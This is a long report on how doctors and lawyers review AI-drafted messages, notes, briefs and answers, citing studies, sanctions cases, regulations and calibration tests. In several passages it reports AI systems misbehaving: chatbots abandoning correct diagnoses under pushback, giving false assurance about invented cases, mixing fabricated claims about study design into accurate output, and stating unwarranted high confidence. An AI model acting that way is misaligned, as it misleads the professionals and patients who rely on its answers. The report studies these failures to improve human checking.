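More than 100 health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, and four contained a significant error. One got a drug's name wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about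 stomach viruses to the family of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor fixed all four drafts. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit therefore does not prove careful review. Afterward, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

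This was a small experiment with fictional patients. No group of doctors wrote replies from scratch, so some of the 20 might have missed the blood clot even without a draft. But a doctor who starts from a finished paragraph about stomach viruses can skip asking herself what is wrong with the child, which she would have to do if she wrote the reply herself.

Clinicians avoid many errors by not using the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of theirs. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran an automated checker on drafts at Stanford. It found an average of 0.27 errors in each draft that clinicians used and 0.69 in each one they discarded. Clinicians therefore seem fairly good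 at discarding bad drafts, but some subtle omissions were more common in the drafts they used, perhaps because nothing on the page looked wrong.

Discarded drafts still take time to read. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which the drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

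The way a doctor edits a draft also affects its accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some chatbot drafts directly, and revised others by telling the chatbot what to fix. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. The chatbot can change other sentences when it revises a draft, so a doctor who checks only the one she asked about may miss those changes.

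### Visit notes and discharge summaries

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error. A physician reviewed 21 errors that survived and upheld 20 of them. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified error, depending on the standard used. Even with identical instructions, one model alone flagged 27.8% of the notes and the other flagged 54.8%. A clinic therefore can't compare two vendors' published error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

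Those figures are for drafts, and doctors correct some errors before they sign. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed orders, such as lab tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and seldom changed the style (7.2%). The study did not count the errors they missed. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use only the sections of the note they consider reliable.

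Discharge summaries look less dangerous. In a 2025 pilot described by Stanford University (2026), hospital physicians received drafts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written overnight from patients' notes. In their feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One physician thought a summary could cause moderate harm. It recorded the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment was already complete and that the pills were to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers saw no risk in that summary.

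The 25% is probably too low, because a physician can't report an omission she didn't notice. But *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* also found little potential for harm across 100 hospital stays. The AI's narratives contained more errors than the doctors' and averaged 0.84 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the doctors'. This somewhat supports the intensive care framework that put discharge summaries in its lowest tier of risk.

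A written standard can help a reviewer look for what is missing. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone's team spent weeks defining a good summary of a hospital stay before it wrote the AI's instructions. The team settled on "complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation free". A reviewer could turn "complete" into a short list, such as new drugs, stopped drugs and test results still to come, and look for each in the patient's record before reading the draft.

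### When the AI comments on a person's work

A doctor who writes the reply herself can ask a chatbot to check it. She has no fluent draft to mislead her, but she depends on the chatbot to find her mistakes. Chen and colleagues' checker gives some idea of how well this might work, although they tested it on AI drafts. For each draft, they gave the checker up to five similar messages from the hospital's archive, with the replies clinicians had sent.

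On 100 drafts, the checker identified 64% of the broad kinds of error that a physician had found. About 41% of the problems it reported were false alarms by the physician's standard. Without the past replies, it found 58%, with 53% false alarms. Only one physician labeled the errors, and another might have labeled some differently.

If the same checker ran in the background, it would miss about a third of these problems. A doctor who knew it was running could easily take the absence of an alert as approval and read her own reply less carefully. Alerts would help only if she acted on them, and officers in the Kenyan trial fully followed only a fifth of theirs.

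### A second reader

A second person is most useful if she has something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a 2018 study by Li Zhou and colleagues in which review reduced the share of notes dictated to speech recognition software that had a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Professional transcriptionists checked the notes against the recordings and cut errors from 7.4 to 0.4 per 100 words. The doctors then cut the rate to 0.3 before signing. But misheard words are easier to find than a missing diagnosis, so a second reader of an AI's advice would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

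A second reader can also make the first one careless, and may trust the first too much. In an invented example, two people would each catch 60% of a draft's errors. If they work independently, 16% of the errors remain. If the second assumes that the first was thorough and catches only 20% of what is left, 32% remain, compared with 30% for one person who caught 70% alone. The second reader should therefore check the draft against the sources rather than rely on the first reader's assurance.

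Checking a draft against its source can miss errors in the source itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in translating what the patient said, they carried over 8 and 10, respectively. If the interpreter left out a patient's remark about hearing loss, a checker who understood only English would find that the note matched the recording.

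### Google's AMIE study

Senior doctors already supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, often by approving their decisions without seeing the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapted this arrangement to AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. The tested version, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but could not diagnose them or recommend treatment. A separate AI agent checked each message and removed any such advice.

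After the interview, g-AMIE prepared a note with the patient's account, any measurements, possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then saw the note and message on one screen with the full conversation. The doctor could edit the note and message, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The patient received no medical advice until a doctor had approved it.

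The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients to compare g-AMIE with early-career doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups, like g-AMIE, had to withhold advice, and experienced doctors supervised everyone. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were also better. Supervising g-AMIE took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

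The comparison was not entirely fair to the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients without being free to advise them. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The better final decisions may also have come from g-AMIE's better drafts rather than better supervision.

The doctor sees the whole conversation, so she can catch a note that misstates what the patient said. Questions that g-AMIE never asked are much harder to notice. One note from the study proposed next steps but did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. An experienced doctor could spot that omission from the facts she has, but she would have to contact the patient to learn of an allergy that never came up.

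In a clinical follow-up that Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported in 2026, about 100 patients talked to AMIE before a primary care appointment. A human supervisor watched each conversation, ready to stop it, but none had to. This is encouraging about the interviews, but the patients then saw a doctor as usual, so the study did not test remote approval.

### Review after the event

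A doctor reviewing g-AMIE's message for approval can still stop a mistake from reaching the patient, but a senior reviewing last week's notes can only limit the damage. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that by then people may have copied a note's errors elsewhere in the record, and other AI tools may have summarized them. A reviewer who finds an invented allergy should therefore search the rest of the chart for it.

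Small samples also miss rare errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. If 10 of the notes had contained a dangerous error, a random sample of 356 would have had a 38% chance of including at least one of those 10. Later review is better at finding common faults, such as a scribe regularly confusing two drugs, which the clinic can then fix for everyone. Reviewers have to apply the same standard before and after a fix to tell whether it worked, because the scribe audit found that changing only the reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

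### A chain for a court filing

Lawyers can look up most of what a brief relies on, and the sanctions cases suggest a chain like this for a brief that a chatbot helped to write:

1. The drafter lists every case, statute, quotation and fact from the trial record, and marks the passages that the chatbot wrote.
2. A source checker who did not work on the draft opens each item in a legal database or the trial record. She confirms that it exists, that the quoted words are there, that it supports the sentence it is cited for, and that it is still good law.
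3. The signer receives the brief and the completed list at least two working days before the deadline. He reads the authorities that the argument depends on and searches for important ones that are missing.
4. The firm keeps a record of who opened which source and when. If anyone changes a checked passage, it goes back to the source checker.

The last rule matters because errors can enter late. In *Farris*, the lawyer made changes to the AI's draft that a check at the start would not have covered. A solo lawyer can't divide the roles, but she can still make the list and go through it on a different day from the drafting. She might also trade source checks with another solo lawyer, if client confidentiality allows. No trial has compared this chain with ordinary review. The extra labor would be hard to justify for a routine motion with two citations.

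Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing false authorities generated by AI. Two of them received $3,000 sanctions. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who works with lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

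Three lawyers were responsible for the brief, but one, the local counsel, had little chance to check it. Sparing him a fine seems fair, since he didn't create the problem and didn't make excuses. But if courts regularly did this, local counsel would have less reason to insist on seeing briefs early. It would be safer for local counsel to agree in advance on a deadline for receiving the brief, and to refuse to sign if it arrives late. The other lawyers would then have to ask the court for an extension, which is embarrassing but much less damaging than a sanction.

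A source check can also be too shallow. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided the same month, removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Someone checking only for false quotations would have passed the revised brief. In what appears to be the same case, the court penalized the lawyer but not his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

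### What official rules require

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reasoned that clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review in an emergency. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria to be more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

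This criterion applies to the product, so a chatbot that displays its sources may qualify even if doctors never open them. Even opening the sources may not be enough to catch errors, as the dermatology experiment with CORA showed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover many AI medical devices and the systems judges use to research and apply the law, but not a private law firm's drafting tool. They don't apply yet; in 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for judges' systems and August 2, 2028 for medical devices.

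Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, divides the tasks in its annual wellness visit between AI and the clinician. Seugling reports that under guidance from November 25, 2026, AI may give the health risk assessment and the depression screen, collect the patient's history, reconcile medication lists and draft the prevention plan. The clinician must review each of these and conduct the visit. Medicare does not currently accept AI for assessing the patient's cognition or for routine measurements such as weight and blood pressure.

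This is the easiest of the three rules to follow, because a clinician can tell which tasks are hers. What counts as reviewing the rest is less clear. CMS's *Annual Wellness Visit*, the official description of the visit, lists a review of current opioid prescriptions. If the AI's medication list leaves out an opioid from another clinic, a clinician who reads only the list will miss it. She would have to ask the patient or check the pharmacy record. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

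### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to check. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 90 minutes for editing. If her clinic buys an AI scribe and fills the time it saves with extra appointments, she will probably have to skim. A manager can find notes that were not reviewed, such as a two-page note signed after eight seconds, by comparing how long notes stay open before signing with how long they take to read.

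The person checking a draft also needs its sources. For a visit note, the clinician needs the recording or transcript, with each statement in the note linked to the passage it came from. Otherwise she is checking the note against her memory of a conversation from several patients ago. For a brief, the source checker needs access to a paid legal database and the trial record, which a firm may not have given to the junior staff who do the checking.

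Skill is harder to confirm because, as many teachers warn, someone who never learned the work can't tell what she is missing. Employers can measure skill by planting errors in drafts, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate at which she catches such errors is plausibly between 67% and 89%. The clinic or firm would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient or court, and vary the errors so that reviewers don't learn to look for only one kind, such as misspelled drug names. Some of the planted errors should be omissions.

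Finally, a reviewer has to be able to reject a draft. A junior lawyer who can delay a filing only by confronting a senior partner an hour before the deadline will rarely do it, even if she suspects false citations. A firm can give her written authority to hold a brief until someone has resolved her objections, and a clinic can let doctors discard drafts without explaining why. Managers should also check how often reviewers use that authority. If a department has approved 5,000 drafts in a row, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Planting errors in some drafts is a good way to find out whether reviewers are still reading.

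## How to judge whether an answer is accurate and relevant

A reviewer who has the time and sources to check a draft, and the authority to reject it, still needs a method for reading it. Most of the method below is ordinary professional care. There is evidence for some of its parts, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

### Before asking

1. Form a view. A note as short as "probably too late to appeal" will do. It is not clear that this makes people more accurate, but without it a lawyer can't tell afterward whether she agreed with the chatbot or just read it.
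2. Decide what would count as an error. For a deadline, that might be a date that is one day out or a rule from the wrong court. For a prescription, it might be any dose that could hurt this particular patient.
3. Put the question without a preferred answer, and include the facts that could change the result. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the chatbot's own list of diagnoses before sharing a clinician's, at least with models that give way easily. With models that rarely change their answers, they suggest treating the output as a separate second opinion and not arguing with it.

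### After the answer arrives

1. Split the answer into separate claims. "This drug is safe in pregnancy and works within two days" contains two, and one may be false.
2. Open the source for each claim that matters. How many claims matter depends on what an error would cost.
3. Find the passage, and read what comes before and after it.
4. Ask whether the passage supports the claim or is only about the same subject.
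5. Check whether anything later has replaced the source.
6. Ask what is missing, starting with the errors listed before asking.

Splitting an answer into separate claims matters because true and false claims can appear together in the same tone. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez (2026) describes using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper. The model gave him accurate tables from his own results, along with three false claims about how he had designed the study. He noticed only because its account didn't match the design he remembered. If he had checked a few numbers in the tables, he would have found them correct and might have trusted the rest.

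Sánchez distinguishes a citation from what he calls a receipt, which another person can follow to the exact evidence for a statement. A footnote citing a 60-page guideline becomes a receipt when someone adds the page number and confirms that the sentence there supports the claim.

### A legal example

Suppose a bakery sues the US Department of Agriculture in federal court and loses. The trial judge mistakenly tells the bakery it has 45 days to appeal. Forty-one days after losing, it hires a new lawyer, who mostly works in state courts and believes that federal appeals are due within 30 days. She asks a chatbot whether a client who missed the 30-day deadline because of a judge's mistake can still appeal.

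The chatbot says yes. It explains that an appeal in a federal civil case is due 30 days after judgment, but that the Supreme Court excuses lateness in "unique circumstances", and it cites *Harris Truck Lines v. Cherry Meat Packers* (1962). (The bakery and the answer are invented, but the law is real.)

| Question | What the lawyer finds |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes. The name, court and year all match in a legal database. |
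| Is the quotation in it? | Yes, though two words prove little. |
| Does it hold what the answer says? | Roughly. The Court let a late appeal go ahead after the trial judge had granted extra time and the party had relied on it. |
| Is it still good law? | Not for this deadline. The Court overruled it in *Bowles v. Russell* (2007) as far as deadlines like this one are concerned. |
| Is it from the right court? | Yes. Supreme Court decisions on federal deadlines bind the federal appeals courts. |
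| Does it fit the facts? | No. When a federal agency is a party, the deadline is 60 days. |

*Bowles* is uncomfortably close to the bakery's situation. A judge gave a man 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed within the 17 days, and the Supreme Court held that his appeal was too late.

The chatbot is right that the bakery can still appeal, but its reason is wrong. The bakery can appeal because it has 19 days left. A lawyer who accepted the chatbot's reason might have taken her time, expecting the court to excuse a late appeal, and missed the real deadline. A lawyer who stopped her research at *Bowles* might have told the bakery to give up. The answer also omits that a party that misses the deadline has another 30 days to ask the trial court for an extension, if it can show good cause or excusable neglect.

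The statement about 30 days is accurate but irrelevant. Thirty days is the deadline in most federal civil cases, so a lawyer who looked it up would find it confirmed. The problem came from her question, which assumed the 30-day deadline and didn't mention the defendant. She would have done better to give the parties and the date of judgment and ask when the appeal was due.

The first question in the table needs more care than it seems to. *Mata* involved an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and UNC Law Library notes that a real but unrelated case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, dates from 2008. Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. A lawyer should therefore check that the name, court and year match, even when the link opens.

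Lexis plans to label four kinds of false citation in court decisions that discuss them: a fictional citation, a fictional case name with a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding from a real case. The first three questions in the table should catch all four. The brief in *Farris* would have passed the first question and failed the next two. LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice* calls this pattern increasingly common. These three questions are not enough for a lawyer, because *Harris Truck Lines* passes all of them.

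### A medical example

A doctor asks a chatbot how to treat a woman's uncomplicated bladder infection. It recommends one double-strength tablet of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, twice a day for three days, and cites a 2011 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. The patient is 78 and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure, and her kidneys work at about a quarter of a healthy young adult's rate (a creatinine clearance of 25 milliliters a minute).

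| Check | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| Dose | It matches the guideline. |
| Guideline date | 2011. The guideline recommends the drug only if no more than 20% of local infections resist it, so she needs recent local figures. She also looks for newer guidance. |
| Age | The guideline covers women before menopause who have no other relevant illness. |
| Kidney function | The drug's label gives half the usual dose for kidneys this weak. |
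| Other drugs | Trimethoprim and lisinopril can both raise potassium, and weak kidneys make this worse. Too much potassium can stop the heart. |
| Pregnancy | Not a concern at 78. |

The recommendation is accurate for the women the guideline covers, but this patient isn't one of them. Halving the dose would account for her weak kidneys but not for the lisinopril, so the doctor should probably look for another antibiotic. The doctor then has to repeat the checks for that drug, because nitrofurantoin, a usual alternative, is a poor choice when the kidneys are this weak.

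Suppose instead that the patient is 29, healthy and ten weeks pregnant. The same answer still passes the checks on dose, kidney function and other drugs. But trimethoprim interferes with folate, which the embryo needs, so doctors usually avoid it in the first three months if another suitable drug is available. The guideline also excludes pregnant women. A doctor who checked only the dose would have approved the answer for both patients.

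Infectious disease doctors have a similar worry about more serious illnesses. *Black Box Warning* predicts that a chatbot will recommend starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection. Prompt treatment is right for most people with HIV, so a doctor could easily find a good source that supports the advice.

### How confident the answer sounds

Checking takes time, so it would help to know which answers need it most, but the way an answer reads is a poor guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

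The researchers then considered every pair of one right and one wrong answer. People rated the right answer higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which a developer can read but an ordinary user usually can't, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that didn't reach the reader.

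In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did get better when the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. The models are old and the participants weren't experts on the questions, but a professional reading outside her own field is in much the same position as those participants.

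### Asking for a percentage

A user can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number. How reliable that number is depends on the model and the task. Three tests from 2026 used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested it on spotting fake portraits. Sánchez had it answer questions from a folder of financial documents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling.

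| Task | Stated confidence minus actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fake portraits | 0.1 points |
| Financial documents | 16 to 17 points |
| Open conjectures | 51 points |

The last two gaps are probably overstated. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of how the model had written them. Khaitan and colleagues let the model pick its own problems, which favors those it had overestimated its chances of solving. Even so, a lawyer who had learned to trust the percentages on one kind of task could be badly misled on another.

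With the financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in all 123 of its answers when it had only the relevant files, so readers couldn't use its confidence to identify the 17% that were wrong. Claude Fable 5's confidence was more informative. It was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found only a very weak link between Fable 5's confidence and its accuracy when it judged writers' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

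ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the squares. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875.

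Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. If a product switches to a smaller, cheaper model without notice, its percentages may therefore lose more reliability than the user expects.

The newest models also differ in how often they are confidently wrong. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon did so in 3.1%. The Claude models tended to understate their confidence.

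The medical evidence is more limited. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on invented cases of probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. It was right in 93.5% of trials overall, and its confidence fell appropriately when information was missing. But when the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's and some of it pointed the other way, the model was right in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. That is a very small sample, but doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on patients with conflicting findings.

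Even well-calibrated confidence percentages would leave users with a lot to check, because they don't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that has a 25% error rate and a typical ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. To cut the error rate to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, she would keep about 38, and 2 of those would still be wrong.

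If a chatbot states low confidence in an answer, that is a good reason to check the answer or look elsewhere, but high stated confidence is not a good reason to skip a check when the stakes warrant one.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

ChatGPT's false assurance to the lawyer in *Mata* was predictable. When a user asks a chatbot whether it is sure, the second reply comes from the same model, with the same gaps in its training, and is based partly on the first answer.

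*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) isolates one source of overconfidence. The researchers gave six open-weight models questions with proposed answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models' confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was presented as their own.

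That suggests an easy improvement, which is to open a new conversation, paste in the answer as somebody else's draft, and ask what is wrong with it. The researchers' version of this made the models' confidence more accurate, but they tested fairly small models on exam questions, so it may help less with the large commercial ones. The reply is also still a prediction, not a check against a source.

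Arguing with the chatbot is no better, and the result can depend on how the user objects. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the simulated clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 73.9% of the time when the clinician asserted it without reasons. GPT-5 with reasoning switched off abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the clinician gave reasons. If a doctor says "I don't think that's right" and the chatbot apologizes, the doctor has learned very little about the patient.

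### Repeating the question and trying a second model

Repeating a question in new conversations can expose errors that appear in only some replies. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times with a clinician's bad plan in the notes. Averaged over the models, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in the plan appeared in at least one reply, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most replies would have removed most of the potentially fatal steps, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones.

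Few doctors will ask a question 20 times, but asking three or four times should show whether the main point stays the same. If it changes, the answer needs a proper check. A changing answer is stronger evidence of error than a consistent answer is of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its replies.

A second model from a different company has different training, but its errors are not independent of the first one's. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and *φ* is the correlation between their errors, then

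$$\text{chance that both are wrong} = p^2 + \varphi \times p(1 - p)$$

Sánchez compared six companies' models and found an average correlation of 0.43 between their errors, or 0.21 after provisional corrections to the grading. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions. With Sánchez's correlations, they would both be wrong on about 11, or about 7 after the corrections. So the second model would be right on only about half to two-thirds of the questions the first got wrong.

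Asking a second model is still useful, since two models that are both wrong may give different wrong answers, and the user can then check the points where they disagree. The best evidence so far that such a signal helps comes from Qazi and colleagues, who tested doctors with a traffic light that averaged three models' ratings. The user needs to give the second model the original question without the first model's answer, because it may otherwise just repeat that answer.

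### Citation checkers

UNC Law Library says that finding and reading the case can help lawyers avoid invented authorities, as can automated citation checkers, but it gives no figures on how many false citations the checkers catch. The checkers are best suited to the first two questions in the legal example, because software can easily search a database for a case name or a quotation. For the fourth question, lawyers have long used citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which flag decisions that later courts have overruled. Either citator should lead the bakery's lawyer from *Harris Truck Lines* to *Bowles*.

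Checking whether a case supports a claim takes interpretation, and an AI checker can get that wrong just as the first chatbot did. A checker that sees only the brief also can't point out a fact the lawyer left out. A program might approve every citation in the bakery's answer about the 30-day rule.

A clean report from the checker may also make people less careful. Chanda and colleagues showed that doctors found it much harder to reject a wrong answer when a citation appeared to support it, and a green tick beside the citation could easily have the same effect. It makes sense to run the checker first, fix the problems it finds, and then read the important sources anyway.

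### Whether training helps

A trial in Pakistan appears at first to be strong evidence for training doctors to use AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians trained to use these models worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher teaches, says the study suggests that access to AI is not enough and that training is essential.

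The trial can't support that conclusion, because both groups had the training. Akhtar (2025) says in the trial's public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, that every doctor would first complete at least 10 hours of training on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. (LUMS gives the length of the course as 20 hours.) The trial randomized only access to GPT-4o, so the difference of nearly 29 points measures the effect of that access.

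This result is hard to compare with that of the American trial in which doctors without such training gained only 2 points from GPT-4. The American doctors scored 74% without any AI, so they had much less to gain, and the model was older.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so the course had not taught them to make full use of it. But according to LUMS, the doctors did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and circumstances that GPT-4o seems to have missed. A doctor's effort may therefore be best spent on checking whether an answer fits the patient.

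*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used planted mistakes to show that trained doctors still miss errors. Hayden and colleagues describe the evidence on medical students as limited.

The closest test in law is the experiment in which brief training raised law students' exam grades, but it didn't measure whether the students caught false statements. There seems to be no comparable trial with practicing lawyers. A better experiment would randomly assign professionals to take a course or not, then give them all answers with a few planted errors, including both false statements and accurate ones that don't fit the case.

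### When not to use the answer

Some answers are not worth repairing. A professional should set the answer aside and use another source if any of these is true:

- She can't open the source, or the chatbot names only "current guidelines" or "settled case law".
- She can open it but doesn't know enough to tell whether it supports the claim, and nobody who does is available.
- She has to act before she can check.
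- The answer depends on a fact she doesn't have, such as the patient's kidney function or the date of the judgment.
- The main point changes when she asks again.
- One of the sources turns out to be invented. The other claims may be true, but it is usually quicker to start again in a proper database than to work out which.

A chatbot won't reliably decline to answer when a necessary fact is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions, so the right response was not to choose any. Some models kept picking a wrong option with high confidence.

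People tend to do the opposite of what the list recommends. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the harder an answer is to verify, the more readily users defer to it. A doctor treating an overdose of a drug she has never prescribed may find a chatbot's detailed plan reassuring, but she should phone a poison center.
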